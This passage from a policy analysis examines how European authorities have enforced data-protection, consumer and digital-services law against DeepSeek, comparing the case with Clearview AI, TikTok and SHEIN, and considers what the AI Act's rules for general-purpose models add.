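An authority can also use both tools. According to the Koordinierungsstelle, Germany's media regulators first ask the platform to delete the content through its reporting system. If it does not, they give it a formal hearing, and they issue an order only if the content is still online afterwards. They issued 16 orders in 2025, for content such as Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred, and platforms deleted nine of the items. Kamp's notices resemble the first step of this procedure, but Apple and Google had no clear reason to expect an order from her if they refused, whereas a platform that refuses a media regulator can expect one.

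Christakis proposes that authorities use their GDPR powers against companies that have an EU presence or cooperate. Against other companies, they could issue an order under Article 9 DSA, but only after exhausting the GDPR's tools. He gives Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, as an example of the enforcement gap this would fill.

DeepSeek might not have qualified for the second track in June 2025. It had refused Kamp's demand and had no EU establishment, but it had just appointed a representative, and Kamp had not tried a formal order against it. A larger problem is that the proposal depends on a power to issue orders to app stores, which Article 9 does not create. Lawmakers may first have to give data protection authorities that power, which German law already gives media regulators.

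The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR on 17 September 2026. Their section on notices and complaints is about how platforms should handle the personal data involved. The 2025 draft took the same approach, advising hosting companies on how to run their notice systems, as King and Nichols (2025) describe in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on GDPR-DSA Interplay*. The draft also told platforms to check that an authority's order meets the requirements of Article 9 or 10 before treating it as a legal obligation to process personal data, according to BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*.

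Under the final guidelines, data protection authorities and DSA regulators should also consult each other when one has to judge whether a company complies with the law the other enforces. This applies even to data protection authorities with no formal role under the DSA. Kamp had informed the Koordinierungsstelle before she sent the notices, but she mentions no contact with the Irish regulator, which supervises both stores.

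## What has made companies comply, and what has not

DeepSeek kept its website open in Italy and its app in the German stores. But in 2025 it also made three changes that European authorities had wanted:

| DeepSeek's change | Date | What an authority had done before |
|---|---|---|
| A privacy policy with a section for European users | 14 February | On 30 January the Garante found that the old policy lacked required information |
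| A representative in the EU | Reported on 28 May | On 21 May the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint one |
| Clearer warnings about false answers | Offered from September, binding from 16 December | On 2 April Italy's consumer authority opened a case |

The new privacy policy gave legal grounds for each purpose of data processing, filling a gap the Garante had named. Hersey (2025), in *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms*, called the policy an apparent attempt to comply, though the policy also added location tracking and web scraping. The Garante's order most likely prompted the change, but the dates alone can't prove it, and several other authorities were questioning DeepSeek at the time.

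There is better evidence that regulators made DeepSeek appoint an EU representative. The February policy named none, although the Garante had listed this as a breach. Eight German state authorities began a joint review of the omission the day the policy came out, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*, but three months later DeepSeek still had no representative. Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application* records that DeepSeek reported choosing Prighter, in Vienna, only after the Greek order. Christakis concludes that the Greek action compelled the appointment, and he is probably right, though the German review may have contributed.

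DeepSeek could obey the Greek order with little effort and keep running its service as before, but obeying the Italian order would have meant giving up its users in Italy.

DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. It resumed them on 28 April after making changes that included letting users opt out of having their chats used for training. Christakis links this cooperation to the regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy models trained on unlawfully used data.

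European users now seem to have the same choice. Christakis quotes DeepSeek's December 2025 policy as giving a right to opt out, although he and Raj found no clear opt-out in that version in their study. The direct quotation is the better evidence, but European authorities have not publicly confirmed that the opt-out works.

DeepSeek has not moved Europeans' data out of China. Its February 2026 policy says that other companies in its group process users' data on its behalf, including for storage and model training. This supports the Berlin commissioner's argument that DeepSeek passes data to Chinese processors.

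### The agreement with Italy's consumer authority

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, objected that DeepSeek did too little to warn users that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek told users just that answers were "for reference only", and it did so in English even when they wrote in Italian.

The AGCM had no easier start than the Garante. Its first letter got no reply, according to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the list of commitments that the company's lawyers in Milan filed. The AGCM then announced the case in its bulletin on 16 June 2025. In late August DeepSeek asked to see the file, and in September it attended a hearing and proposed a settlement, which it later revised. The AGCM (2025) accepted these commitments:

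- a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, and another on the registration page
- a further warning in answers about medical, legal or financial matters
- a full Italian translation of the terms of use
- technical work to reduce false answers, such as filtering out poor training data

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments to Italy's competition authority, the AGCM. If it breaks them, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. In April 2026 the authority reported that the permanent warnings were in place (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

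DeepSeek's reason for complying is documented in this case, since it made the commitments to close the case. The terms probably mattered more than the threat of a fine. The AGCM would have had as much trouble as the Garante collecting money in China, but it offered to close the case without finding a breach in return for changes that were easy for DeepSeek to make. The AGCM reached similar agreements with Mistral, a French AI company, and with the Turkish company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI, so having an EU establishment seems to have made little difference when the changes were this easy.

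The agreement is hard to reconcile with the Garante's order. DeepSeek cannot show a warning to a user in Italy without processing that user's data, which the Garante had prohibited. The AGCM's decision does not mention the prohibition.

DeepSeek promised the AGCM that it would show its Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address. It could use those addresses to block the same visitors, which weakens its claim to the Garante that it could not technically block access from Italy.

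### What a representative is liable for

DeepSeek's EU representative, Prighter, does not have to pay the company's GDPR fines, though this was once unclear. Under Recital 80 of the GDPR, a representative should be subject to enforcement proceedings if the company it represents breaks the law. Some representatives had tried to negotiate large indemnities from their clients, according to Mishcon de Reya's *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR says EDPB*. In its final guidelines of November 2019, the EDPB ruled out "substitutive liability" and left representatives liable only for their own record-keeping and replies to authorities.

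The Digital Services Act is stricter. Article 13 requires an online intermediary with no EU establishment to appoint a legal representative, whom authorities can hold liable for breaches of the Act. An intermediary is a service that transmits or stores other people's information, such as a hosting company.

In the case brought by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, the communications regulator Agcom argued that DeepSeek's chatbot works as a search engine and therefore falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user switches that function on, and that even then it answers some questions from what it learned in training. It added that the DSA covers a search engine only if it is an intermediary service, and that Agcom had not shown that DeepSeek is one. The AGCM's position is more convincing than Agcom's for ordinary chats, but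 less clearly so for web searches. Agcom reserved the right to act under the DSA but has not publicly done so. If it did and succeeded, DeepSeek would need a representative willing to share its legal risk, and that representative would presumably want some control over how DeepSeek behaves.

### Clearview AI and uncollected fines

Clearview AI, an American company, gathers photographs of faces from the internet and sells a tool for identifying people in them, mainly to police forces. Like DeepSeek, it has no EU establishment. Four EU authorities have fined it:

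| Country | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not showing that it had obeyed the order that came with the fine |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the breaches continued |

These sums total €95.7 million, excluding the additional Dutch penalties. Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. The French and Greek fines were still unpaid when the Dutch authority announced its own, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

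Clearview did not challenge these decisions in court. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reports its argument that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. But the second half of the targeting rule covers companies that monitor people in the EU, even if they sell them nothing. Clearview has little reason to test its argument in court while nobody can collect the fines.

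According to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024), the Dutch authority cannot send a bailiff to the United States or switch off servers outside the EU. It has therefore looked into whether Clearview's directors could be held personally liable, and whether they could be arrested on entering the EU. Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 for similar reasons, since prosecutors can pursue managers as well as companies and can use EU-wide criminal procedures. The complaint has had no reported result, so it is still unclear whether criminal law works better than fines.

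Authorities can act more easily against Clearview's customers in the EU than against the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview's tool. Authorities could also fine European businesses that put customers' data into DeepSeek's chatbot.

Unlike Clearview, DeepSeek has European users to lose. Christakis doubts that this gives regulators much leverage. He argues that DeepSeek treats Western markets as optional, and points out that its downloads rose by 960% during the period of greatest regulatory pressure. That figure is worldwide, so it shows that DeepSeek can grow without Europe, but not that it is indifferent to losing it. DeepSeek has hired lawyers in Milan and a representative in Vienna, which suggests that it wants to stay in Europe as long as doing so takes little money or effort.

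### TikTok and SHEIN in Ireland

TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance but runs its European business through a company in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead authority. In May 2025 the regulator announced a fine of €530 million, €485 million for unlawfully transferring users' data to China and €45 million for failing to inform users properly about the transfers. Staff in China could open European users' data remotely, and TikTok had not shown that the data were protected there to EU standards. The regulator gave TikTok six months to bring its processing into line with the GDPR and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it did not.

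TikTok appealed, and in late 2025 the Irish High Court put the order on hold until it had decided the appeal, so the transfers could continue. Irish law also does not require a company to pay a GDPR fine while its appeal is pending. Having an Irish office had therefore not led to quick compliance. But if TikTok loses, the regulator can enforce the decision against its Irish company and assets, while the Garante has nothing comparable to use against DeepSeek.

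Before the fine, TikTok had also started a €12 billion programme to store Europeans' data in Europe. Its need to protect its large advertising business there may explain the spending as well as any single regulatory decision could. DeepSeek does not offer to store Europeans' data in Europe.

SHEIN, an online clothing retailer founded in China, also has an Irish company, and the Irish regulator has opened an inquiry into it, though an inquiry does not establish a breach. The regulator can demand documents from an office in its own country, so it does not have to send its questions through an embassy, the way the Garante sent its order to DeepSeek.

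### The open weights and their European hosts

Removing an app from a store has no effect on copies of DeepSeek's models. People download the weights from other websites, and the MIT licence allows them to pass the files on. Christakis reports that a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 1,000 modified versions. These would remain even if DeepSeek deleted its originals.

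Luxembourg's data protection authority addressed DeepSeek's weights in February 2025 by advising against installing the model's files, according to Christakis and Raj. The advice was not binding, and the GDPR would rarely support a ban on running the model privately.

Regulators can deal more easily with companies that run DeepSeek's weights for others. In 2025 the French cloud companies Scaleway and OVHcloud offered a smaller model derived from R1, and Nebius, based in Amsterdam, offered R1 itself. The French and Dutch authorities can act against these hosts directly, but they would have less to object to if customers' text stayed on EU servers.

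In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB advised companies that use someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. If the model still contains such data, the developer's breach can also make another company's use of the model unlawful. An authority could therefore ask a European company what it had done to check R1. The company might have no good answer, because DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its training data. The authority could enforce an order to stop using the model, but the order would hurt a European business for a breach by DeepSeek and leave every other copy in use.

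### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks. These rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then, such as R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026.

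A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative under Article 54 of the AI Act. The representative checks and keeps the model's technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and inform the Office. A GDPR representative has no duty to resign.

But Article 54 exempts open-source models whose weights are public, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and by the number of word fragments in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the model from which the company built R1, that gives:

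6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold, so on this estimate V3 would be exempt. A later model could exceed it, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because many businesses use it. Even for an exempt model, DeepSeek must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has not publicly taken any of these steps against DeepSeek.

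These powers would solve some of the problems in the data protection cases. One decision would cover the whole EU, so DeepSeek could not satisfy the Greek authority and ignore the Italian one. The Commission could also test the open weights without DeepSeek's help, whereas Berlin's commissioner could not inspect servers in China. But a fine would be just as hard to collect. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, it would depend on DeepSeek to carry it out, and copies already on other people's computers would still work.

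The AI Act may also provide a way to block the website, which the Garante lacked. When the same company develops a model and the chatbot built on it, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot. Under Article 14 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, such an authority can have internet companies restrict access to a website, without DeepSeek's cooperation, if there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk. But the AI Office would have to prove that risk, and the AI Act does not prohibit storing users' chats in China.
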